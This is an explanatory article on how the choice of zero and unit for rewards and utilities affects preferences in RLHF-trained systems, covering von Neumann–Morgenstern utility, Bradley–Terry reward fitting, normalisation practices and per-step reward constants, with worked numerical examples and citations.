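# How the Choice of Reward or Utility Scale Affects What AI Systems Prefer

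## What reward and utility numbers mean, and which changes of scale are harmless

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI systems, chiefly language models, on people's judgements of their output. Developers use it for tasks that have no answer key, such as writing poems or giving advice. Readers can't check a poem against a correct answer, but they can usually say which of two poems is better. Developers use many such judgements to build a *reward model*, a learned function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number meant to reflect how good people would judge the response to be. They then train the language model to produce responses that receive high numbers.

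Reward scores have no natural zero or unit. If one reward model gives every response ten points more than another, or twice as many points, the two still rank the responses in the same order. Economists and philosophers have a similar freedom to choose the zero and unit of *utility functions*, which assign numbers to outcomes so that a higher expected number means a more preferred prospect. Some changes of scale leave a trained system's behaviour unchanged and others reverse which option it favours, depending on the kind of change and on what developers do with the numbers afterwards.

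### The usual order of work

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a process that starts with instruction tuning, which teaches a pretrained model to follow requests. Developers then collect comparisons, fit a reward model to them, and use it to train the language model.

To collect comparisons, developers show annotators two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. Some also ask how strong the preference is. Annotators for Anthropic's early Claude models marked an eight-point scale from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. But Lambert says in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on the subject, that almost everyone trains only on which response was chosen and which was rejected. This discards any information about how much better the chosen response was.

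Developers then adjust the reward model until its scores fit the verdicts. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which converts the difference between two responses' rewards into the probability that people choose one over the other.

The system being trained is called the *policy*. It gives a probability distribution over responses for each prompt. The policy produces a response, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. *Training Overview*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook, describes the objective as a proxy reward for human preferences combined with a distance-based regulariser. The regulariser penalises the policy for moving away from the *reference policy*, which is the model as it was before reward training.

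### Ordinal and cardinal scales

On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers matters. If a person ranks three responses, the scores 1, 2, 3 and the scores 1, 2, 100 record the same ranking. Any *monotone transformation*, a change of the numbers that keeps their order, gives an equally good record. Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024) note in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* that applying any strictly increasing function to a valid utility function for a ranking gives another valid one.

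A cardinal scale, also called an interval scale, shows how far apart values are as well as their order. Celsius and Fahrenheit are familiar examples. Their zeros and degree sizes differ, so it is meaningless to call 20 °C twice as hot as 10 °C. On both scales, though, the step from 10 °C to 20 °C equals the step from 20 °C to 30 °C. Celsius is converted to Fahrenheit by multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32. This is a *positive affine change*, which multiplies every value by the same positive number and adds the same constant. (Many philosophers and economists call this a "positive linear transformation".) It can change the zero and the unit, but it preserves the ratios between differences.

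Distances between utilities are harder to observe than distances on a thermometer. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who gave expected utility theory its modern form in the 1940s, measured them with lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the method with a person who likes a holiday in Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. The person compares Bangkok for certain with a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the chance of Cardiff is varied until the two options seem equally good. If they seem equally good when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok's utility lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. Bangkok therefore gets 0.75 if Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, or 4 if Amsterdam is set at 1 and Cardiff at 5. Multiplying the first set of numbers by 4 and adding 1 gives the second.

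Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that this always works for a person whose preferences over lotteries meet four conditions:

- Completeness: the person can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: the comparisons do not run in circles.
- Continuity: for any outcome ranked between a better and a worse one, some lottery over those two is exactly as good as the middle outcome.
- Independence: mixing the same third prospect into two lotteries, with the same probability, does not reverse their order.

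For such a person there is a utility function *u* whose expected value ranks all lotteries as the person does. It is unique up to a positive affine change, meaning that any other function *v* whose expected value gives the same ranking has the form *v* = *au* + *b*, with *a* greater than zero. The holiday example shows why. Once somebody picks numbers for the worst and best outcomes, the person's preferences among lotteries determine the rest, so *a* and *b* express the only two free choices.

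### One choice on three scales

Option A gives a result worth 10 for certain. Option B gives a result worth either 25 or 0, each with probability one half. The table shows the choice between them on the original scale *u*, after a positive affine change, and after a square root.

| Scale | A | B's two results | Expected value of B | Higher option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *u* | 10 | 25 or 0 | 12.5 | B |
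| 3*u* + 7 | 37 | 82 or 7 | 44.5 | B |
| √*u* | 3.16 | 5 or 0 | 2.5 | A |

All three scales rank the individual results in the same order, from best to worst 25, 10 and 0, but the square root reverses the choice between A and B.

The affine change is safe because the expected value of 3*u* + 7 is three times the expected value of *u*, plus 7. This applies to both options, so the one with the larger expected value stays larger, whatever the probabilities. Square roots don't work this way, because the expected value of a square root is generally not the square root of the expected value. Taking square roots shrinks the distance from 10 to 25 far more than the distance from 0 to 10, which makes the gamble much less attractive.

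Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lottery test also shows the difference. On the scale *u*, a 0.4 chance of the 25, and otherwise 0, is as good as a certain 10, since 0.4 × 25 = 10. Changing the scale to 3*u* + 7 describes the same chooser in other units, so the break-even chance is still (37 − 7)/(82 − 7) = 0.4. Taking the square root raises it to 3.16/5, about 0.63, which describes a different, more cautious chooser. B offers a chance of 0.5, which is enough for the first chooser but too little for the second.

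A nonlinear change of scale doesn't necessarily reverse a particular choice. B stays ahead when every value is raised to a power above roughly 0.76, and squaring the values widens its lead to 312.5 against 100. But a positive affine change never affects the verdicts of expected utility theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*. Any other monotone transformation of a scale with at least three distinct values reorders some pair of prospects.

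### Whether people's judgements supply a cardinal scale

Developers of RLHF rely on von Neumann and Morgenstern's result to justify representing preferences with a single number, but Lambert argues that essentially none of its conditions hold for the people who label the data. Their preferences change during and after labeling, vary with context and framing, and can be cyclic when the material is complex, so that someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Their preferences also depend on many qualities, such as honesty, tone and length, which the reward model combines into one number.

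People other than annotators also violate the conditions. The economist Maurice Allais described one such violation in the 1950s. Many people choose $2,400 for certain over a lottery with 33 chances in 100 of $2,500, 66 of $2,400 and one of nothing. Many of them also choose 33 chances in 100 of $2,500 over 34 chances in 100 of $2,400. No utility function fits both choices, so changing the scale cannot help. The first choice requires 0.34*u*($2,400) to exceed 0.33*u*($2,500) + 0.01*u*($0), and the second requires the opposite.

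*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that a scalar utility assumes a person can weigh every value against every other, which may be false. It also argues that even a rational agent need not maximise expected utility.

These are serious objections to treating a reward as a measurement of what somebody wants, but they do not affect the arithmetic of training. An algorithm that maximises the expected value of a number ranks its options the same way after a positive affine change to that number, whether the number came from a coherent person, an incoherent one or a random generator. The uniqueness result is therefore well supported as a description of the optimiser, but much less so as a description of the annotators.

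Von Neumann and Morgenstern recovered distances between utilities from choices between lotteries, but RLHF annotators normally compare one definite text with another. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what can be learned about a reward from different kinds of data, even with unlimited samples. Error-free comparisons give only ordinal information, which the paper shows is not enough to find the best policy when actions have uncertain results. Comparisons with errors can give more. If annotators make mistakes more often when two options are close in value, and at the rates given by the Boltzmann formula (the same formula as in the Bradley–Terry model), then how often they prefer each option shows how far apart the options are. The cardinal content of a reward model thus comes from an assumption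 about human error, and the paper notes that many other patterns of error would not supply it.

### Four meanings of a changed preference

The statement that a new scale "changed what the system prefers" can refer to four different things.

An AI system's "preference" can refer to any of four things. The *ranking of single responses* is which of two definite texts gets the higher number. The *ranking of uncertain prospects* compares options that are each a set of possible results with probabilities, as in the choice between A and B. A whole policy is a prospect in this sense, since it produces different responses with different probabilities. The *response the trained policy gives most often* is a fact about behaviour after training and may differ from what the reward model ranks highest. The *combined ranking* is the order that results when developers combine several rewards or the preferences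 of several people.

A change of scale can leave one of these alone and alter another:

| What may change | After a positive affine change | After another monotone transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of single responses | Never changes | Never changes |
| Ranking of uncertain prospects | Never changes | Can change |
| Response the trained policy gives most often | Stays the same if training only maximises expected reward; can change otherwise | Can change |
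| Combined ranking | Can change if only some of the rewards or people undergo it | Can change |

Taking the square root of every reward keeps outcomes in the same order. This doesn't change the best policy when the system can pick its outcome directly, but it can when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose three responses to a prompt score 25, 10 and 0, and training maximises only expected reward. The best policy always gives the response that scores 25. After a square root the scores are 5, 3.16 and 0, and the best policy is the same. Now suppose an agent must choose between a safe action worth 10 and an experiment that yields 25 or 0 with equal chance. On the original scale the experiment is better, with an expected reward of 12.5. After the square root its expected reward is 2.5, so the safe action, now worth 3.16, is better.

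A change of scale can also alter how a system behaves without changing which option it ranks highest. Skalse and colleagues prove that rescaling the reward preserves the set of optimal policies but changes policies that choose each action with a probability that grows exponentially with its value. If a system chooses between two responses whose rewards differ by 1, with probabilities proportional to the exponential of the reward, it picks the better one about 73 per cent of the time. Doubling both rewards raises that share to about 88 per cent. A user would notice the difference, even though the preference is the same in all four senses.

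Changing the unit of one reward can change a ranking based on the sum of several rewards. Doubling a helpfulness reward does not change any ranking based on helpfulness alone, but if developers add it to a safety reward they have not doubled, helpfulness counts for twice as much in the total as before. Combining different people's utilities is harder, because each person's utilities have their own zero and unit, and people's preferences do not determine how to convert one person's unit into another's.

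### The simplest case, and what falls outside it

Scale does not matter when there is one reward, training maximises its expected value and nothing else, and the change is positive and affine. Write *r* for the reward, and suppose one policy has an expected reward of *R*₁ and another of *R*₂. After the change to *ar* + *b*, the difference between them is

(*aR*₁ + *b*) − (*aR*₂ + *b*) = *a*(*R*₁ − *R*₂).

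The constant cancels, and the positive factor *a* can't change the sign of the difference. So every pair of policies keeps its order, including pairs where neither policy is the best.

Multiplying rewards by a positive number and adding a constant to them are worth distinguishing, because some training set-ups tolerate one but not the other. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls them "positive linear scaling" and "constant shift". Skalse and colleagues give the example of comparing stretches of behaviour of any length. Multiplying the reward for every step by a positive number preserves the order of all such stretches, but adding a nonzero constant does not, because any change that preserves the order must keep zero at zero.

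Most real systems lack at least one of the conditions of the simplest case. These features can break it:

- a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, or a bonus for varied output
- a cap on the reward, or any other bend in its scale
- tasks of different lengths, when developers add a constant at every step
- *normalisation*, a rule that fixes the zero, the unit or both, when it sets them differently for different prompts
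- a second reward in the same objective
- preferences from more than one person
- training that stops before the policy reaches its optimum

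## Fitting a reward model to comparisons, and what fixes its unit

For a prompt *x*, the Bradley–Terry model sets the probability that people choose response A over response B at

P(A over B) = σ(*r*(*x*, A) − *r*(*x*, B)), with σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Here *r* is the reward, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If A and B have equal rewards, each has a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. A's reward minus B's reward equals the log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance that people choose A to the chance that they choose B.

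To fit the reward model, developers look for the *r* that makes the recorded verdicts as probable as possible. For every comparison they take the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the chosen response, and they add these up. The total is the log-likelihood:

L(*r*) = Σ log σ(*r*(*x*, chosen) − *r*(*x*, rejected)).

### Each prompt has its own free zero

Each term in the log-likelihood depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Suppose a reward model gives two poems written for one prompt scores of 2 and 1. Adding 100 to both scores gives 102 and 101. The difference is still 1, so the predicted choice probability and the log-likelihood stay the same. The scores of two answers to a legal question can stay as they are or shift by a different constant. In general, replacing *r*(*x*, *y*) with *r*(*x*, *y*) + *c*(*x*) leaves the log-likelihood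 unchanged for any function *c* of the prompt.

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, shows that when Bradley–Terry scores reproduce the choice probabilities for one prompt, they are unique up to an added constant, provided the comparisons connect all the responses. If annotators compare A with B and C with D, but never compare across the two pairs, a different constant can be added to each pair's scores.

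The verdicts therefore can't show whether a poem that scores 102 is a better answer to its prompt than a legal answer that scores 0 is to its own. The network gives each answer a score, but the zero point comes from the network's starting parameters and how it generalises. The same caution applies to ratings of whole language models. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) fits Bradley–Terry ratings separately for each judge and set of contestants, with one contestant fixed at zero, and warns that ratings from different fits can't simply be subtracted.

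For plain reward maximisation these separate constants are as harmless as a single one, because the policy doesn't choose its prompts.

### Noise in people's choices fixes the unit

Multiplying the rewards changes the fit. For reward gaps of 1, 2 and 3, the model predicts that people choose the better response 73.1, 88.1 and 95.3 per cent of the time. If people actually choose it 73.1 per cent of the time, a gap of 1 gives an average log-likelihood of −0.58 per comparison. Doubling the gap lowers this to −0.66, because the model then predicts more consistency than people show. One unit of reward is therefore the gap at which the model predicts that people choose the better response 73.1 per cent of the time.

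This unit depends on a convention. Write *u* for the utility people attach to a response and *k* for response sharpness, which is how consistently they choose the option with higher utility. Then

P(A over B) = σ(*k*(*u*(A) − *u*(B))).

Choices reveal only the product of the sharpness *k* and the utility gap. A sharpness of 2 with a gap of 1 predicts an 88.1 per cent chance of choosing the higher-utility option, and so does a sharpness of 1 with a gap of 2. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) makes the same point about a reward that is a weighted sum of several qualities, and removes the ambiguity by requiring the weights to add up to one. Reward models usually set *k* to 1 instead. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) lists this among the assumptions needed to get the Bradley–Terry model from a wider family of models. Elo ratings use a different scale, on which one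 unit of log-odds is 400/ln 10, or about 174 points.

Once developers have set *k* to 1, any change in the annotators' consistency appears as a change in the rewards. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates annotators with different amounts of noise. Doubling the noise has the same effect on choices as halving every reward gap, so annotators who labelled a pair correctly 90 per cent of the time would do so 75 per cent of the time. A reward model fitted to the noisier labels would give that pair a gap of 1.10 instead of 2.20. The annotators' values and the ranking of responses are unchanged, but a penalty or second reward of fixed size would count for twice as much relative to the fitted reward.

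Reward models are usually tested on accuracy, the share of pairs they rank correctly, which does not detect a change of scale. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are. Multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies the variance of the rewards by 100 but leaves accuracy unchanged. For this reason, developers often standardise a fitted model's rewards, which replaces the unit set by choice noise with another one.

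### Agreement and importance

A reward gap measures how consistently people choose one response over another, which need not match how much the difference matters. Suppose 95 per cent of choices on a spelling prompt favour the better response, against 60 per cent on a medical prompt. The fitted gaps are ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 and ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41, a ratio of about 7. Making the better response ten percentage points more likely then raises expected reward by 0.29 on the spelling prompt and 0.04 on the medical prompt. If the policy can improve on only one of them, training favours the spelling prompt, even if the medical stakes are five times higher. The 60 per cent may come from people who are each unsure or from two groups that firmly disagree, and the likelihood is the same in both cases.

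In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) note that nearly everyone prefers a text without an obvious spelling error, and accurate health information to dangerously wrong advice. Bradley–Terry assigns both improvements about the same gap because people agree on them equally, even though they differ in importance. Whitfill and Slocum also prove that no algorithm given only which response won can always pick the best available model, because wins don't indicate how much a gain on one prompt matters relative to a loss on another. In their example, one model wins two prompts out of three by 0.2 each, while its rival wins the third by 100.

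Their remedy is to ask annotators how much they would pay for each improvement. They collected these amounts from five annotators for over 25,000 pairs of responses. Training on the amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56 per cent less squared error than training on choices alone. This is limited evidence for the remedy, because a model trained on payments should predict payments better, and squared error also penalises a model whose unit differs from the payment scale even if its ratios are right. They also report that the amounts have thinner tails than a logistic curve and count this against Bradley–Terry, but Bradley–Terry assumes logistic noise in repeated choices between the same two responses and doesn't restrict how gaps vary from one pair to another. Their examples of pairs with equal agreement but unequal stakes are stronger evidence.

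A vote close to 50 per cent is also ambiguous. Xing distinguishes pairs that are close in value from pairs where the difference is large but hard to notice, such as a fluent answer with a subtle error. In his model, each comparison has an attention multiplier, which acts like a separate *k* for that comparison. If attention is the same everywhere, it only rescales the reward. If it varies, the fitted ranking can be wrong even when the majority is right on every pair. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C, and annotators compare each pair equally often:

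| Comparison | Share choosing the better response |
|---|---|
| A against B | 55% |
| A against C | 60% |
| B against C | 90% |

Response A wins most of its comparisons with B and most with C, but the Bradley–Terry fit scores B highest, at 1.25, with A at 0.96 and C at 0. When every pair is compared equally often, the fit ranks responses by the sum of their win rates. B's sum is 1.35 and A's is 1.15, because B beats C so easily. The unit varies from pair to pair here, and forcing the data onto one scale reverses the majority preference for A over B.

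Xing looked for evidence of differences in attention among voters on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two language models. The votes contained cycles too large for sampling error to explain, so no single score per model could reproduce them. Differences in attention would produce such cycles, but so would differences in taste. A set of perceptual judgements provides more direct evidence, because some people's choices were about six times as sensitive as others' to the same difference.

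### Unanimous verdicts

Noise in the comparisons sets the unit, so comparisons without noise leave it undetermined. Suppose annotators compare A and B *n* times and choose A every time. The log-likelihood is *n* log σ(*g*), where *g* is A's reward minus B's. It keeps rising toward zero as *g* increases but never reaches it, so no finite value of *g* fits best. Similarly, if the responses in one group win every comparison with responses outside it, raising all the group's rewards by the same amount always improves the fit.

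In practice something other than the verdicts stops the growth. Developers may end training early, or subtract a penalty for large scores. With a penalty of (λ/2)*g*², the best gap satisfies

*n*/(1 + eᵍ) = λ*g*.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* adds a penalty of this kind, with λ = 0.01, when it refits its ratings to estimate their uncertainty. At that strength, ten unanimous verdicts give a gap of 5.2 and a hundred give 7.2. Making the penalty ten times stronger cuts the gap for ten verdicts to 3.4. The preference is unanimous in all three cases, and the gaps differ because of the penalty and the number of verdicts.

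Whitfill and Slocum observe that preference datasets typically contain only one comparison of any two responses, so the verdict on a pair is usually unanimous. The gap between their fitted rewards stays finite because the network must fit many similar pairs at once, some with opposite verdicts. A network flexible enough to memorise each pair separately would keep widening the gaps as long as training continued.

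### Other models of noise

Bradley–Terry assumes logistic noise. The probit model, an older alternative, assumes normal noise, so the gap is the z-score whose cumulative probability equals the observed share of choices.

| Win rate | Bradley–Terry gap | Probit gap |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.28 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 1.64 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.33 |

The probit numbers are smaller throughout, but not all by the same factor. The gap for 99 per cent is 11.3 times the gap for 60 per cent under Bradley–Terry and only 9.2 times under the probit. Switching between the models therefore changes the relative sizes of the gaps and can reverse a choice between policies, which a uniform rescaling could not do. Suppose a careful answer beats a plain answer 90 per cent of the time, and a brilliant answer beats the plain one 99 per cent of the time. One policy always gives the careful answer.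 Another gives the brilliant and the plain answers half the time each. With the plain answer at zero, the careful policy scores 2.20 and the mixed policy 2.30 under Bradley–Terry. Under the probit they score 1.28 and 1.16, so the ranking reverses.

More data can help developers choose between the two models. Bradley–Terry predicts that the brilliant answer beats the careful one 91.7 per cent of the time, while the probit predicts 85.2 per cent. To see the difference, developers would need many repeated comparisons of the same answers, which they seldom collect.

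### What the data leave undetermined

A reward function is *partially identifiable* when even unlimited data fit several different versions of it. Skalse and colleagues describe behaviour as a sequence of steps, each with its own reward. Leaving aside rewards for steps that can never occur, their results for comparisons are:

| Data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of stretches of any length | Nothing |
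| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | A constant added to every run's total, and some freedom in spreading the total over the steps |
| Error-free comparisons of stretches of any length | Always the unit, and in some environments the ratios between gaps too |
| Choices between lotteries over complete runs | The constant, the unit, and the same freedom in spreading the total |

Noisy comparisons of stretches of behaviour fix even the zero, because annotators can compare a stretch with an empty one, whose total reward is zero. RLHF is closer to the case of complete runs, but it has more free constants because its annotators compare only responses to the same prompt. Noisy comparisons fix the unit only if the sharpness *k* is known, as Skalse and colleagues assume.

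Whether the remaining freedom in choosing a reward function matters depends on what the function is used for. Skalse and colleagues call this freedom harmless when every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result. It is harmless when noisy comparisons are used to find an optimal policy in the environment where annotators made them, but it may not be when the comparisons are error-free.

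Using a learned reward in a new environment is riskier, especially if it was learned from an expert's demonstrations. Suppose an action is equally likely to succeed or fail. Rewards of 10 for success and 0 for failure average 5, as do rewards of 0 for success and 10 for failure, so the expert behaves the same way under both. If the chance of success rises to 90 per cent, the averages become 9 and 1. These results assume unlimited data and annotators whose errors follow the noise model exactly, and Skalse and colleagues caution that real annotators' errors are unlikely to do so.

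### Regret in place of reward

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, try to remove the free choice of zero on the reward scale. They argue that people judge an unfinished answer by imagining how it will continue and what the writer could have done instead. So they interpret a preference as a judgement about *regret*, the gap between the best value achievable from a given point and the value of what the system did.

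Their setting includes a penalty for leaving the reference policy, with strength β, the KL coefficient. Let *s* be the prompt and the answer so far, and *o* the next step. They show that every reward function with the same best policy π* gives that step a value of

*Q*(*s*, *o*) = β log(π*(*o*|*s*)/π_ref(*o*|*s*)) + *b*(*s*),

where π_ref is the reference policy and *b*(*s*) is an arbitrary number for each point. The best achievable value from *s* is *b*(*s*) itself. Subtracting *Q* from it cancels *b*(*s*) and leaves only the logarithmic term, with its sign reversed. If the system that wrote the answer did not continue optimally, regret also includes β times a measure of how far its later steps strayed from π*. This term doesn't contain *b*(*s*) either.

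The algebra supports the claim of invariance. But for whole responses to one prompt, the Bradley–Terry likelihood is already invariant, since the prompt's constant cancels in every comparison. Regret makes a difference when annotators compare partial answers that have reached different points, because *b* then differs between the two sides. Kim and colleagues also argue that shifts that are harmless with unlimited data can affect learning from limited data, making the policy more cautious or more adventurous. They did not test this by shifting the rewards in an experiment.

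Kim and colleagues' evidence is a set of benchmark scores for their method, RePO. They compared it with several other methods, including direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. When trained on 16,000 pairs labelled by an AI judge, a model with 1.7 billion parameters reached a length-adjusted win rate of 36.6 per cent on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark with RePO and 23.9 per cent with DPO. KTO, which learns from good-or-bad labels, reached 34.7 per cent and beat RePO on the Arena-Hard benchmark at both model sizes they tried. In the mathematics experiments, they tuned the settings only for RePO, which gave it an advantage. These scores suggest that RePO is a competitive training method, but they don't isolate any benefit from invariance.

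The proposal also does not fix the unit. If the best achievable value is 7 and the system's step is worth 4, the regret is 3. Adding 100 to both values leaves it at 3, but doubling them raises it to 6. RePO puts regret into the same logistic formula as Bradley–Terry, so choice noise still sets the unit. Developers must also still choose β. Kim and colleagues set β to 1 for RePO and 0.1 for DPO, and they describe the principled choice of such parameters in reward maximisation as an open problem.

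## Choosing the zero and the unit, and when adding a constant matters

Fitting a reward model leaves its zero arbitrary and ties its unit to how consistently the annotators chose. Developers often replace both before they train the policy. They subtract a number *m* from each reward and divide the result by a positive number *s*:

new reward = (*r* − *m*)/*s*.

Subtracting *m* and dividing by *s* is a positive affine change if both are the same for every response. Dividing by *s* changes the balance between the reward and any penalty for moving away from the reference policy, because developers usually subtract the penalty afterwards. Subtracting *m* is harmless for most chatbots, but it can reverse a preference when a system receives a reward at every step and can influence how many steps it takes.

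### Where the zero and the unit come from

Developers get *m* and *s* from several places:

- A reference set: they score a fixed collection of responses before training, and use its mean and standard deviation for the whole run.
- A running history: they update the mean and standard deviation as new rewards arrive.
- The current batch: they use the mean and standard deviation of the responses in one training update, then compute new ones for the next.
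- Human-written or reference answers: they subtract the average score of these answers, which moves the zero and leaves the unit alone.

Suppose three responses in a batch have raw scores of 2, 4 and 6. With some invented figures for the other sources, the new scores are:

| Source | *m* | *s* | New scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference set | 1 | 2 | 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 |
| Running history | 3 | 2 | −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 |
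| Current batch | 4 | 1.63 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| Human-written answers | 5 | 1 | −3, −1, 1 |

Every row keeps the order of the responses and the ratio of the gaps, but the history and batch figures change during training. The response with a raw score of 4 gets a standardised reward of 0 in this batch, but would get −1 in a later batch with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2. The average standardised reward in each batch is always zero, so it can't show whether the policy is improving.

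*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early OpenAI paper by Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), scaled its reward model so that rewards for a reference set of responses from the starting language model had mean 0 and variance 1. In some experiments, the researchers kept collecting labels during training and refitted the reward model 19 times, each time with a new random final layer. Without a fixed scale, the zero and unit could have changed sharply at every refit.

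*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) set the zero at the average score of human-written summaries. OpenAI did the same in 2022 for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, using demonstrations written by its labelers. A positive score therefore means that the model's output scored above the human average, though the human-written text for the same prompt may have scored higher still. If the human summaries of two posts score 3 and −3, and the model's summaries both score 1, the model scores lower than the human on the first post and higher on the second.

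*RLPR* (2025) sets the zero separately for each prompt. Its reward starts from a score based on the probability that the model gives to a known reference answer after writing out its reasoning. It subtracts the same score computed without the reasoning. If the two scores are 0.70 and 0.55, the reward is 0.15, so the model gets no credit for an answer it could have guessed anyway. (The method also clips the result to the range from 0 to 1.)

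Openly documented methods of the past few years normalise rewards in different ways. Lambert finds large differences between open-source RLHF tools, and he uses "normalization" in another sense, to mean squeezing all rewards into the range from 0 to 1. Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, report that most open-source implementations of PPO normalise rewards using the mean and standard deviation of a reference set. PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, is a common training algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. *OpenRLHF* (2024), which describes one of these tools, lists reward normalisation followed by normalisation of the advantages, which measure how much better each response scored than a baseline. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) standardises over each batch. *Dream2Reward* (2026),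 a method for training robots, estimates its normalising figures once for each task and then holds them fixed.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a way to set the zero while fitting the reward model. TRL, an open-source training library, can add a penalty for mean rewards that differ from zero. The Bradley–Terry likelihood is the same for every choice of zero, so even a small penalty can set the zero without making the predictions worse. Other developers standardise rewards separately for each prompt, which gives each prompt its own zero and unit. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) did this in *Does RLHF Scale?*

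The method used to set the zero and unit may matter less than other training settings. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, divided rewards by a running standard deviation and saw the same training patterns as without it. Their final method still standardises rewards with a running mean and variance, combined with clipping and a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. They credit policy constraints such as this penalty with keeping long runs stable.

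### One reward for one complete response

RLHF normally gives a language model one reward for each complete response, so a constant *c* added to every reward cancels out when two policies are compared. The same holds with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, because the penalty depends on the policy's probabilities and not on *c*.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses this freedom to make its reward models' scores easier to compare. After the experiments were over, it shifted each model's scores so that the starting policy's average reward was 0. The shift could not affect best-of-*n* sampling, in which a system generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

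Subtracting a mean before training is still useful, because training estimates the direction of improvement from a limited sample. Suppose a policy chooses between two responses with rewards 11 and 10, and gives the better one with probability σ(θ), where θ is its only parameter. When the two responses are equally likely, the slope of the log-probability is 0.5 for the better response and −0.5 for the other. The usual estimate multiplies the sampled response's reward by its slope, which gives 5.5 for the better response and −5 for the worse one. These average 0.25, a small push toward the better response, but single samples point in opposite directions. After subtracting the mean reward of 10.5, both estimates equal 0.25.

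*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) gives this reduction in variance as the reason for standardising. It adds that noisy estimates slow training and sometimes lead it to a worse policy. Adding a constant can therefore affect the policy that developers end up with, even when it doesn't change which policy is best. Standardising also makes below-average rewards negative, so each update lowers the probability of the responses that received them.

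Adding a constant is harmless only if every response receives the same amount of it. Training algorithms often treat each token (a word or part of a word) as a step, and they may multiply a reward by a discount factor γ for every step of delay. Ziegler and Stiennon set γ to 1, so delay did not reduce the reward. With γ = 0.99, adding 10 to every final reward would favour short answers, because the 10 would be worth 6.1 at the start of a 50-token response and only 1.4 at the start of a 200-token one.

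A fixed penalty causes a similar problem. Lambert advises developers to run the reward model only on responses that reach their end marker, and to penalize those that run too long. Suppose the penalty is −1 and finished answers score between −4 and −2. The policy then earns more reward by continuing until the system cuts it off than by finishing. Adding 5 to the reward model's scores makes finishing better, because finished answers now score between 1 and 3 while the penalty stays at −1.

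### Options that take different numbers of steps

In many tasks, a system receives a reward at every step. Suppose option A takes 2 steps and ends with a reward of 10, while option B takes 5 steps and ends with a reward of 12. All earlier steps give a reward of 0. Adding *c* to the reward at every step changes A's total to 10 + 2*c* and B's to 12 + 5*c*.

| Added per step | A | B | Higher option |
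|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 12 | B |
| 1 | 12 | 17 | B |
| −0.5 | 9 | 9.5 | B |
| −1 | 8 | 7 | A |

The preference reverses when *c* falls below −2/3. At −2/3, the constant adds up to −2 over B's three extra steps, which cancels B's lead of 2. Multiplying every reward by a positive number still can't reverse the preference.

A developer may want this reversal, since subtracting 1 at every step is a sensible way to make a delivery robot hurry. But the subtraction expresses a preference for finishing sooner, so it does more than change the scale.

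Tasks that never end don't have this problem if they use a discount factor below 1. Adding *c* at every step then adds

*c* + γ*c* + γ²*c* + … = *c*/(1 − γ)

to the value of every policy. With *c* = −1 and γ = 0.9 this is −10, so two policies worth 50 and 47 become worth 40 and 37. The constant cancels because every policy receives it for ever. When a task can end, a policy that finishes early stops receiving it.

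The same reasoning applies to standardising per-step rewards. *Dream2Reward* points out that its fixed standardisation preserves the order of the rewards over time. This is true of single steps, but complete attempts may not keep their order. If the mean reward per step is 0.5, subtracting it lowers the total reward of a 20-step attempt by 10 and that of a 40-step attempt by 20. The subtraction is safe when all attempts have the same length, and riskier when the robot can end an attempt by succeeding or falling over.

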